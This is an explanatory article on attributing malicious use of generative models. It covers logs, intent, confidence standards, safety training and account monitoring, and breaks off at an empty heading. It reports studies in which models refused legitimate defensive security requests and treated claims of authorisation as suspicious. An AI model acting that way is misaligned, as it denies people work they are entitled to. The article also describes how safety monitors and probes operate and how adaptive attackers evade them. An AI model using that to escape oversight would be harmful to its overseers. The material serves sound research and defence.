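# Attributing malicious use of generative models: intent, provenance and accountability

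## What does it mean to attribute malicious use of a generative model?

A generative model is an AI system that produces text, images, sound, video or code in response to a request. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and an organisation that offers the model to users in its own product or service is a deployer. A minority of people use these models for fraud, hacking, propaganda or violence. Attribution means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, what produced a harmful output, who was behind it and why.

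The term "attribution" comes from computer security. Clark and Landau wrote in the *Proceedings of a Workshop on Deterring Cyberattacks* that attribution on the internet can refer to the owner of a machine, its location or the individual responsible for what it did. With generative models, there are four things to find out: which model produced the output, which account requested it, which person or organisation controlled that account, and what they intended by requesting or using the output. People often confuse these, and treat a company's statement that it has banned an account as a finding about who was responsible.

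### One message, four questions

An invented case shows how much answers to this question can differ. Anna, a retired teacher in Lisbon, gets a private message on a social media service from someone who claims to be an investment adviser. In fluent Portuguese, the sender offers her early access to a trading platform that does not exist and asks for a deposit of €3,000. Dana runs the fraud. Marek, a clerk in her office who speaks no Portuguese, pasted an English text into a chatbot and asked for a translation, using an account that a colleague had registered. Another employee sent the translation to Anna from a stolen social media profile. The case is realistic enough. In one fraud operation described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the scammers used the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, most often for translation.

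Anna has only the text to help her find out which model wrote the Portuguese. Two kinds of marking might help. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer places in an output, during or after generation, so that a detector can recognise it. A signed origin record is cryptographically signed data, attached to a file, about how the file was made and what has changed in it since. But a pasted chat message has no file to carry such a record, and Marek's chatbot may not watermark its text. Anna would then have only the style to go on, and a human translator or an older translation program could have written the same sentences. Even a firm answer would be of little use by itself here, because the lie was complete in English before any model processed it.

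The developer's usage log, a stored record of requests, outputs, tool actions, times and account details, could show which account asked for the translation, but the relevant entry is hard to find. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to act on an operator's behalf. The victim can't see which account caused the harm, and the company hosting the model, which can see the account, doesn't see the harm. The paper cites a 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in one of its own evaluations, and the origin became clear only when the two investigations connected.

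Anna's case has the same gap. Her social media service can identify the profile that wrote to her, but nothing visible links that profile to the chatbot account. If she reports the exact wording and the date, and the developer agrees to search, it may find a match, though the search may fail if somebody in Dana's office rephrased the text or the developer has since deleted the log. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised investigator plant a distinctive string, such as an odd reference number, in material the agent will read, and then ask the hosting company to search a narrow time window for it. This should also work on Marek if he pastes Anna's reply into the chatbot for translation. They concede that ordinary investigation can already solve single cases by combining platform records, financial trails and legal process, but argue that it cannot keep up with the number of incidents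 that agents will generate.

Suppose the search succeeds, and the account's registration details, payment card and network addresses lead to Marek's colleague, who did not type the request. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, compares this with a car that has killed a pedestrian: the police can know who owns the car without knowing who was driving. Lin also separates specifying an individual from identifying one. Typing rhythm, for example, may show that the same person sat at the keyboard on two occasions, but naming that person requires a database that links the rhythm to a name. Even identifying Marek would not establish Dana's role. Lin treats "who did it?" and "who is to blame?" as different questions, and technical evidence alone cannot answer the second. Wage payments, office messages or a colleague's testimony might connect Marek to Dana. The developer will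 normally have none of these, although in one of the networks that OpenAI banned, the scammers had used ChatGPT to translate messages between supervisors and staff.

Attribution can also involve judging the user's purpose. Marek asked for the translation of an investment offer, which is a dual-use request, meaning one that can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Honest firms ask for the same thing every day. He may know that the platform is fake, he may think he works in marketing, or he may be acting under threat. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network in which some conversations referred to detention and escape attempts, and the company could not determine the circumstances of each person involved. An investigator could therefore correctly identify the model, the account and the typist but still be wrong about the typist's intent. With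 agents, there may be no malicious intent to find. Chocron and colleagues imagine a firm that deploys an agent to stop customers from cancelling, and the agent ends up sending harassing messages that nobody at the firm wanted.

Investigators don't have to take the questions in this order. OpenAI's inquiry into the Cambodian network began on the victims' side, with a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp. Lin points out that some events are so unlikely to be accidents that investigators presume bad intent before they have any suspect. Anna's bank could presume bad intent behind the €3,000 transfer on the first day.

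### Three ways of reaching a model

How much of this evidence exists depends on how Marek accessed the model. If he used the developer's own app, one company holds the request, the translation and the account details. It can also run a classifier, a program that sorts prompts, outputs or accounts into categories such as permitted and suspect. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human review. The developer cannot see where the text goes after Marek copies it out of the app, and the social media service can see the text being delivered but not how it was drafted.

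Marek might instead have used a writing tool from a small software firm that sends its customers' requests to the developer's model through a programming interface. The software firm, as deployer, knows Marek's login. The developer receives his request under the firm's account, perhaps among thousands of others, and cannot see the tool itself or what it did to the text beforehand. A deployer can narrow this gap by sending a code for each end user, such as a scrambled username, so that the developer can follow one user's activity without learning who the user is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends such codes but does not require them. Deployers still have some incentive to send them, because when OpenAI's systems detect suspicious cybersecurity activity on certain models, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the deployer's entire organisation if it sends no codes, but only the affected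 user if it does.

The remaining route is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer seeing the use. If Marek ran such a model on the office computer, no outside company would hold a log, and Chocron and colleagues say their method does not cover this case. Investigators would have the message, the social media service's records, the money trail and, if the police seized it, the computer. The log would be missing because he ran the model on private hardware. Many people instead use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can log requests against accounts like any other vendor.

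A fraudster loses little by giving up the best closed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and a much weaker model can translate a sales pitch. For political messaging, *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found in experiments that small, locally run models could already produce usable content in an assigned persona. Threat actors, the people or groups that a company judges to be using its service to cause harm, may also use different models at different points of one operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes. Each developer's logs then cover only part of the operation.

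### Attribution as a matter of degree

Investigators of network intrusions have faced such broken chains for decades. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the most useful account here. It describes attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels, rather than a problem that is either solved or not. On the tactical level, analysts ask how the incident happened in technical terms. On the operational level, they ask what it was, meaning the attack's architecture and the attacker's profile. On the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why.

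Certainty tends to fall from the tactical level to the strategic. Analysts may be able to establish from forensic traces how an intruder got in, but they can only approach a motive by forming and testing hypotheses. Rid and Buchanan allow that crime is a partial exception, since a wish for money is easier to identify than a political aim. Dana's purpose is therefore easier to establish than that of someone who commissions anonymous political posts. The four questions fit these levels only roughly. Finding the model and the account is mostly tactical work, grouping many accounts into one operation is operational, and identifying the controlling organisation and its intent is strategic.

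A stated degree of confidence matters because uncertainty accumulates across steps. If an investigator has a 90 per cent chance of being right at each step, given that the earlier steps are right, the chance of being right at all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66 per cent. Several clues about the same step, however, can strengthen one another. In Lin's example, several radars each report a faint target in the same place. Any one may be mistaken, but it is very unlikely that all are, provided they work independently. Clues about people are often not independent. Investigators have inferred an attacker's country from working hours and from language settings. Both are easy to fake, as Rid and Buchanan note, and one careful operator can fake them together.

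They favour widening the "aperture", their word for the range of sources that investigators can bring to a case. When intruders broke into US defence and research networks in the late 1990s, the digital traces were not enough. Analysts added intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead images of suspected buildings before they attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An AI developer has a narrower aperture, but it has one advantage over the victim of a break-in, because the person it is looking for was a customer and may have left months of conversations behind. Investigators also devote money and attention to a case roughly in proportion to the damage, so a single loss of €3,000 may never get past the tactical level, even if the case could be solved.

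Since the result is an estimate, Rid and Buchanan want analysts to express it in terms of probability. Some AI companies do this. In its report on the Cambodian network, OpenAI wrote that the accounts "very likely originated in Cambodia" and were "likely" operating in or around one particular city.

### What each use of attribution requires

How certain an attribution must be depends on what it will be used for. Blocking an account requires the least certainty. A developer that wants to stop Marek needs to identify the account and have good grounds for thinking that it breaks the rules, but it does not need his name, and it can reverse a mistake. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that, for products built on its interface, the company may delay a response while it runs further checks on a possible violation, and may block an individual user when it has high confidence in one. Warning victims requires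 a different kind of knowledge. The social media service can tell Anna that the offer is probably a fraud without knowing which model translated it or who Dana is, and a needless warning does little harm.

Compensation and prosecution both need a named party. In a US civil claim, Lin explains, a judge or jury need only find responsibility on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a court may exclude evidence that investigators gathered improperly. An article on US cybercrime cases in the Italian outlet Formiche states that this standard "goes far beyond 'highly likely'", and that technical analysis is rarely sufficient on its own to prove an individual's guilt. A finding in the "very likely" range can therefore justify closing an account but fall well short of what a conviction requires. The prosecutor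 must also address the accused person's state of mind, for which the law has its own categories. The earlier stages of a police investigation have lower standards, such as reasonable suspicion and probable cause.

Sanctions against a foreign group or government usually involve no trial. Officials rely on intelligence assessments, which in the United States carry high, moderate or low confidence, and Lin stresses that even a high-confidence judgement may be wrong. Lawyers disagree about how much proof international law demands when one state responds to another's wrongful act. The cyber law reference site of CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn, gives the standard as what a reasonable state would do in similar circumstances, and finds no duty to publish the evidence. Jeremy K. Davis, whose paper is presented in ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?*, argues for a stricter standard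 for countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes in reply to a wrong. He contends that the law allows no error about the culprit and so in effect requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Rid and Buchanan conclude that in practice governments decide when an attribution is good enough to act on.

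## Why does a prompt seldom show what its author intends?

The prompt is usually the first evidence a developer has when it investigates an account. It reliably records what a person asked for, but it is much weaker evidence of intent. Some people state a harmful aim outright, but many requests are dual-use and don't reveal the person's aim.

### Attackers and defenders ask for the same things

Someone who asks which household chemicals form a dangerous gas may want to make the gas or to avoid making it by accident while cleaning a bathroom. Anthropic discusses this question in its constitution, a document about how its Claude models should behave. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that Claude should assume good intent in this case. This rule determines how Claude should treat everyone who asks, without establishing what any one of them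 wanted.

Real chat logs contain many requests of this kind. For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.2 million conversations between users and chatbots and found 14,727 English prompts about digital security and privacy. They sorted these into nine topics, drew 50 from each, and read the 450 closely. A third asked for general knowledge. Defensive requests made up 11.8 per cent, and requests for help with attacks or with getting round restrictions made up 6.9 per cent, or 31 prompts. That last figure doesn't estimate how common malicious use is, because the researchers took equal numbers from common and rare topics and had already removed conversations flagged as toxic. The category is also broad enough to include a user who wanted to open a private browsing window that an employer had disabled.

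One of the defensive prompts was a request for a reply to a fraudulent email, written as if from a potential victim, to waste the scammer's time. This practice is known as scam-baiting. Kim and colleagues compare it with the opposite case, in which a scammer asks the same model to polish a phishing email, which tricks its reader into giving up money or passwords. Both people want a friendly, believable message that deceives a stranger. If Anna, the retired teacher in the earlier example, decided to scam-bait her "investment adviser", her request to a chatbot might look much like one from Dana's office.

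In computer security, this overlap leads models to refuse legitimate requests. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 prompts that students wrote while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in a US competition. All the prompts served a legitimate defence, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them, if evasive and watered-down answers count as refusals. The models refused 30.5 per cent of prompts that contained a term such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the rest. They refused most often when students wanted to close weaknesses in a system (43.8 per cent) or analyse malicious software (34.3 per cent).

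In these refusals, the models seem to have reacted to how close a request was in meaning to harmful ones, not to a crude list of forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained programs to predict which prompts a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A program that used only attack terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. A defender's request is necessarily close in meaning to harmful ones, because defending a system involves understanding the attack.

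### Anyone can state a good purpose

The scam-baiter told the chatbot what the reply was for, but a scammer could give the same explanation. In the chat logs, one user wanted to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, "for educational purposes". Another prompt cast the model as a security consultant and asked for a hundred browser exploits "so we can review and fix them". Either explanation may be true, but a liar could type it as easily as an honest user, so it does little to show which of them wrote the prompt.

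A developer can train its models to distrust claims of authorisation or to believe them, and either choice can harm people. In the competition data, the models refused 21.8 per cent of prompts in which students mentioned their authorisation, for example by saying that they were on the defending team, and 11.6 per cent of the rest. The whole gap could arise because people mention authorisation mainly when they ask for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the claims and sent the same tasks again, and refusals fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts at deception.

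In a different kind of test, other models gave more information when a user explained the request. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, gave 14 models 398 queries that look harmful and assigned each a harmless purpose. In one, a student on a marketing course asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media. For each purpose they drew up a checklist of the information an honest user would need, with about 18 items on average. Given only the query, the models supplied between 10.5 and 37.6 per cent of the items. When the first message included the purpose, the range rose to between 25.1 and 72.1 per cent, so the models had been able to supply more than they did. Simulated users who explained themselves over several turns got between 37.0 and 75.2 per cent. Users who only objected to a refusal, without giving new information, did much worse.

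The share of conversations with at least one clearly harmful answer also rose for every model once users explained themselves. It went from 7.9 to 12.2 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 9.4 to 65.0 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B, an open-weight model. Longer conversations may account for part of the rise, because they give a model more chances to produce a harmful answer. More importantly, the purposes in this experiment were true by design, and a developer has no such guarantee with real users. A model that answers more freely when a student mentions a marketing course will do the same for an impostor. Evidence that could confirm the claim, such as proof of enrolment or employment, is outside the conversation.

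### Harm that comes after the answer

Marek's translation request contained no suspicious words and no cover story. Anna was harmed because someone sent her the translation and because the trading platform did not exist, and the prompt included neither fact. Much of what people ask generative models to do is similar ordinary work, such as translating, editing or summarising, and its purpose depends on how people use the result.

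Human translators have had to think about this for longer. The code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest. Courts have also treated translation as part of a crime. A man named Mehanna was convicted of providing material support to al-Qaeda, and his acts included translating extremist books and videos into English. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites both examples and examines whether language models show similar restraint.

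One study had nine models perform nine ordinary tasks on each of 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, including hate, self-harm and violence. An automated moderation tool then judged the 12,213 responses from each model. On average, translation produced harmful responses 51.2 per cent of the time, summarising 40.0 per cent and polishing the text 31.9 per cent, but writing new posts on the text's topic did so only 7.1 per cent of the time. Across all tasks, the rate was 4.3 per cent for Llama 3, 35.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 38.9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models did not reliably produce fewer harmful responses, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 21.7 per cent.

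These figures measure how often models passed harmful text along, not how often they would help someone with a harmful aim. An accurate translation of a hateful text is also hateful, so the moderation tool will tend to flag it regardless of who asked for it. A content moderator, a court interpreter or a historian may need exactly that translation. Chu and colleagues also found that most models could recognise harmful material if told to look for it. In a smaller test on 94 hateful texts, telling the models to check the material first cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations from 100 to 27.7 per cent, and the rates of five other models to below 5 per cent. The same check would probably not stop Marek, because a polite sales pitch contains nothing hateful or violent.

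A person can also split a project into harmless-looking requests across several sessions or models, so that no single conversation reveals the aim.

### Judging the answer instead of the motive

When the motive is so hard to read, a developer can instead consider what the answer would allow someone to do. OpenAI adopted this approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. Until then, it had mainly trained its models to comply with or refuse a request depending on whether they judged it acceptable. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how brittle this could be in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They asked o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered one version of the question but refused another that asked for the same information and sounded more suspicious.

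Their alternative, safe-completion training, has two stages. In the first, the model learns from example answers that take OpenAI's written safety policy into account. It learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second stage the model produces answers of its own, and each receives a reward:

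reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 if the answer complies fully with the policy, 0 if it seriously violates it, and in between for minor violations. Helpfulness can be direct, when the answer does what the user asked, or indirect, when it offers sound reasons and useful alternatives. The formula multiplies helpfulness by safety, so a zero on either makes the result zero. A complete but dangerous answer might score 1 × 0 = 0, a curt refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a safe overview with good alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview.

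OpenAI also changed the policy that defines a safe answer. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. It is now whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation" by materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. A user who asks how car thieves work can therefore get a broad overview of well-known methods. Motive still matters, however. If a user declares a wish to blow up a building, the model should refuse even information that it would otherwise give.

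Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. They tested two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, then o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers also tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of its unsafe answers had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

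OpenAI's own models did this grading, but human reviewers who had not seen the company's policy broadly agreed with them. In the controlled pair, the reviewers judged 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 per cent. They judged 90 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85 per cent of o3's, and found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56 per cent of comparisons and o3 in 32 per cent.

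In the automated grading of the controlled pair, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, where the model replaced bare refusals with safety information and alternatives. The gain was small for dual-use prompts, which matter most to an honest user whom the model might suspect. The controlled model became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity, although the researchers think those extra failures were mostly minor.

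Developers can use part of the idea without giving up refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for instance, has the model refuse the same requests but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### One task, three framings

Comparing average scores on unrelated prompts cannot show whether a model responds to intent, because the malicious prompts may also be more technical or more specific. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is designed to isolate the effect of intent by keeping the underlying task fixed within each of its 115 sets of seven prompts. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. Another model wrote the prompts, and four people checked them.

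A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked each response as safe or unsafe and rated its helpfulness. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get a utility score, much as OpenAI's reward does, so an unsafe response scores zero. They tested 20 models, ten of which appear below. The last column shows the average difference in utility between the best and worst responses to differently worded versions of the same dual-use request.

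| Model | Utility, all three versions | Utility, dual-use version | Variation between rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
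| Qwen3 32B | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

No model could score 1.0 in the first column, because there is often little a model can safely do with a malicious request. The dual-use column is more informative, and even there the best score is 0.63.

Uppaal and colleagues also counted how often a model stayed safe on all three versions of a task. This rate can be much lower than average safety. A model that fails on exactly one version of every task is safe 67 per cent of the time, but never on all three versions. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on all three versions more often.

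The wording of a request had a large effect on whether models answered safely, even when its purpose stayed equally unclear. Across five phrasings of the same dual-use request, models gave only safe answers in 53 per cent of cases and only unsafe ones in 21 per cent. In another 25 per cent, safety depended on the phrasing. Whether a model refused or answered in full is therefore a poor guide to what the user wanted, and investigators should not treat a logged refusal as proof of bad intent.

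The general answers that safe-completion training encourages were also often judged unsafe. When models stayed on the topic of a dual-use request but left out the practical steps, the grader judged 58 per cent of the responses unsafe, compared with 52 per cent of direct answers. An overview can still reveal a weak point or a useful mechanism. Models may also give overviews mainly when a request is especially risky, which would raise the figure. When models substituted a safer task and gave concrete help with it, the grader judged only 19 per cent of the responses unsafe. The true rates may be higher, because in a check on 120 prompts the grader rated the harm of dual-use responses well below the human average. Despite its safe-completion training, GPT-5.4 often gave unsafe detail in response to requests that, when asked separately, it had correctly answered called for limits.

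The benchmark is limited as evidence about real misuse because its malicious prompts state or strongly imply a harmful aim, which a careful criminal would avoid doing. Its dual-use prompts are closer to what an investigator is likely to find in a log.

### What a partial answer costs an honest user

Users tolerate partial answers better than refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 45 neutral queries with a benign and a malicious motive. A request for classic jokes, for example, might come from a humorist compiling a coffee-table book or from someone who wants to turn the jokes against a group of people. In an experiment using 20 of these queries, 480 participants took on assigned motives and gave 3,840 ratings of prepared responses. Each response was a bare refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance or a full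 answer.

Participants liked full answers best, whatever their motive. Of the other four kinds of response, they preferred partial compliance, which lowered ratings such as satisfaction and helpfulness less than half as much as a bare refusal did. Motive alone explained almost none of the differences in ratings, and whether the response matched expectations mattered most. Participants with malicious motives took refusals somewhat worse, but on this evidence an irritated reply is a weak sign of intent. The participants were also playing a role, and someone planning a real crime may react differently.

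User satisfaction is a limited measure of whether a partial answer is good enough. In this experiment, partial compliance meant a deliberately vague reply that never admitted to holding anything back, so a user could be satisfied with it and act on it without knowing that something important was missing. OpenAI's approach is more candid. *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, its summary for general readers, describes a pyrotechnics question from someone who may be preparing a Fourth of July display, doing a school project or building explosives. GPT-5 openly declines to give the electrical figures or the probability of a misfire. It refers the user to fire-safety standards, the manufacturer's data and certified firing systems, and offers a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers.

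Suppose the user is a licensed pyrotechnician planning a permitted display. She already works under those standards and has the manufacturer's data. She wanted the calculation, and she still has to do it herself. The answer would probably score 3 on OpenAI's own four-point scale, the score for partial help or suitable alternatives, and the reward formula would credit it for indirect helpfulness. Training can thus favour an answer that does not help an expert. The model has followed its policy correctly, since the figures would be just as useful to a bomb-maker and it cannot confirm that she is licensed unless the developer has checked her profession in advance. She may lose only an hour, but a defender with an intruder already in the network may not be able to wait that long.

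Judging the output works best where danger increases with detail, as it does with explosives and pathogens, because the model can explain the principle and leave out the figures. Leaving out detail doesn't work for Marek's translation, because any version accurate enough to be useful to an honest broker also gives Dana everything she needs. To stop him, the developer has to look at the rest of the account's activity and weigh any sign of fraud against how rare fraudsters are among its users.

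## How reliably can monitoring find malicious users?

A company with millions of users cannot read every conversation, so it relies on software to flag a small share of them and on people to review those. How reliably this finds malicious users depends on the accuracy of both the software and the reviewers. It also depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of users who are malicious.

### From a flag to a ban

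OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the automated tools the company uses to monitor what ChatGPT users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, and some are reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Others compare material with a list. Hash matching, for instance, turns an uploaded file into a short code and compares it with the codes of files already known to be illegal. Anthropic combines similar tools. According to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), it can run several classifiers on a conversation at once, each designed to detect a specific type of harm.

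A hash match is strong evidence that someone uploaded a known file, but Marek's sales pitch would not match any known file. Specialised classifiers also leave gaps. Anthropic lists ordinary fraud and scams as outside the scope of the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, so another safeguard would have to catch him. OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024 mentions human investigators who search for accounts that defraud people.

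When an OpenAI tool flags a conversation or account, a trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI says that automated systems may pick up signs of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer study or find a violation. In the most serious cases, OpenAI also decides whether to tell the police. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account, though the user can appeal. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

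Lesser violations can add up to a ban. The 2024 report describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may end access after repeated misuse. The violations it counts typically come from human review.

Reading a user's whole history matters because people rarely announce a plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests on ambiguous conversations about violence and self-harm in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. The company therefore combines safety signals from several conversations. It has also trained the model to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company flags as potentially high-risk. A user flagged by mistake can therefore get less help without being banned.

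Checking every exchange with a second language model as capable as the first could double the cost of running the service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Google has adopted for its Gemini models. A probe is a small program that scores a prompt using the numbers a model computes internally while processing it. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds little cost. Google's researchers set two thresholds on the score. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and only those in between go to a language model for a decision. One such combination of probe and language model made fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost.

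Kramár and colleagues tested probes for detecting hacking requests. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the probes' design. The new designs still did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adjusting their prompts. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks therefore tends to overstate the share of determined attackers a company catches.

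### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and that a classifier flags 95 per cent of the malicious accounts and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. A flagged account is then probably harmless. The classifier flags 95 malicious accounts and 9,999 harmless ones, so by Bayes' rule the probability that a flagged account is malicious is about 0.9 per cent.

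The probability that an account is both malicious and flagged can be worked out in two ways. One multiplies the share of accounts that are malicious by the share of those that the classifier flags. The other multiplies the share of all accounts that the classifier flags by the share of those that are malicious. Since the two products are equal, dividing by the probability of a flag gives the figure an investigator wants (the vertical bar means "given"):

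P(malicious | flag) = P(flag | malicious) × P(malicious) ÷ P(flag)

Flags come from malicious and harmless accounts alike, so:

P(flag) = P(flag | malicious) × P(malicious) + P(flag | harmless) × P(harmless)

With the numbers above, the numerator is 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095 and the denominator is 0.000095 + 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.010094. The probability that a flagged account is malicious is therefore about 0.0094. Among a million accounts, the classifier flags 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of the accounts it flags are malicious.

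The table shows how this changes with different assumptions. The detection rate of each check stays at 95 per cent throughout.

| Assumptions | Malicious accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious accounts, 1% false positives | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100 malicious accounts, 0.01% false positives | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 malicious accounts, 1% false positives | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
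| 100 malicious accounts, two independent checks with 1% false positives each | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 100 malicious accounts, two checks, the second repeating 30% of the first's false positives | 90 | 3,000 | 3% |

Suppose 100 of a million accounts are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 of them but also flags 1 per cent of harmless accounts. Only 0.94 per cent of its flags would be correct, and catching all 100 malicious accounts would raise that share only to 0.99 per cent. Even if the false positive rate fell to one in 10,000, a flag would still be slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

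*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to software that monitors computer networks for intrusions. Axelsson imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each touching ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits the performance of such software more than the detection rate does.

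He also thought, based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. A reviewer at an AI company who spent ten minutes on each of the 10,094 flags in the example would need about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks, to find 95 malicious accounts. That reviewer may well start to skim the flags after dismissing a hundred harmless users in a row.

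*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes the same point about users instead of log records. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is costly, and ignoring signals, which makes the software useless. OpenAI's practice of warning users and counting violations is similar, because the company need not judge a user on one weak signal.

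A company can also make its flags more reliable by searching a group in which misuse is common instead of searching all its users. OpenAI's investigation of the Cambodian scam network, for example, began with a lead from WhatsApp. Suppose such a lead narrows the search to 200 accounts, half of them malicious. If the classifier is as accurate in this group as elsewhere, it will flag 95 malicious accounts and one harmless account, so about 99 per cent of its flags will be correct.

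### What a second check adds

Sending every flagged account to a second check could greatly raise the share of flags that are correct. If this check also detects 95 per cent of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, it will flag about 90 of the 95 malicious accounts and 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones already flagged. The share of correct flags then rises from 0.9 to 47 per cent, but monitoring misses about five more malicious accounts.

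However, the errors of two checks are usually related. The 1 per cent of harmless users whom a hacking classifier flags are disproportionately security students, professional testers and programmers whose work resembles an attack. A second classifier trained on similar examples will flag many of the same people. If it repeats 30 per cent of the first one's false positives, 3,000 harmless accounts remain flagged and only 3 per cent of the flags are correct. A human reviewer who reads the same transcript, and cannot find out whether the user works for the company whose network is being tested, has little more information than the classifier did.

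Two checks can also miss the same malicious accounts. If both miss politely worded fraud, the second cannot catch the accounts the first let through, because they never reach it.

Experiments on network intrusions show that the reliability of a second check depends heavily on the information it receives. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of alarms raised by earlier stages of detection software. In one group of designs, Google's Gemini reduced false alarms but also dismissed real attacks, so the share detected fell from 53 per cent to between 30 and 41 per cent. In the design the paper recommends, the earlier stages passed on fewer false alarms and more evidence about each attack. Gemini 4 then cut false alarms from 13.3 to 3.3 a day without dismissing any attack that those stages had found. A smaller model cut them only by half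 and dismissed one attack. Even the best result left a third of the attacks undetected, and misuse of a chatbot may be harder to recognise than an intrusion.

### How much an excuse is worth

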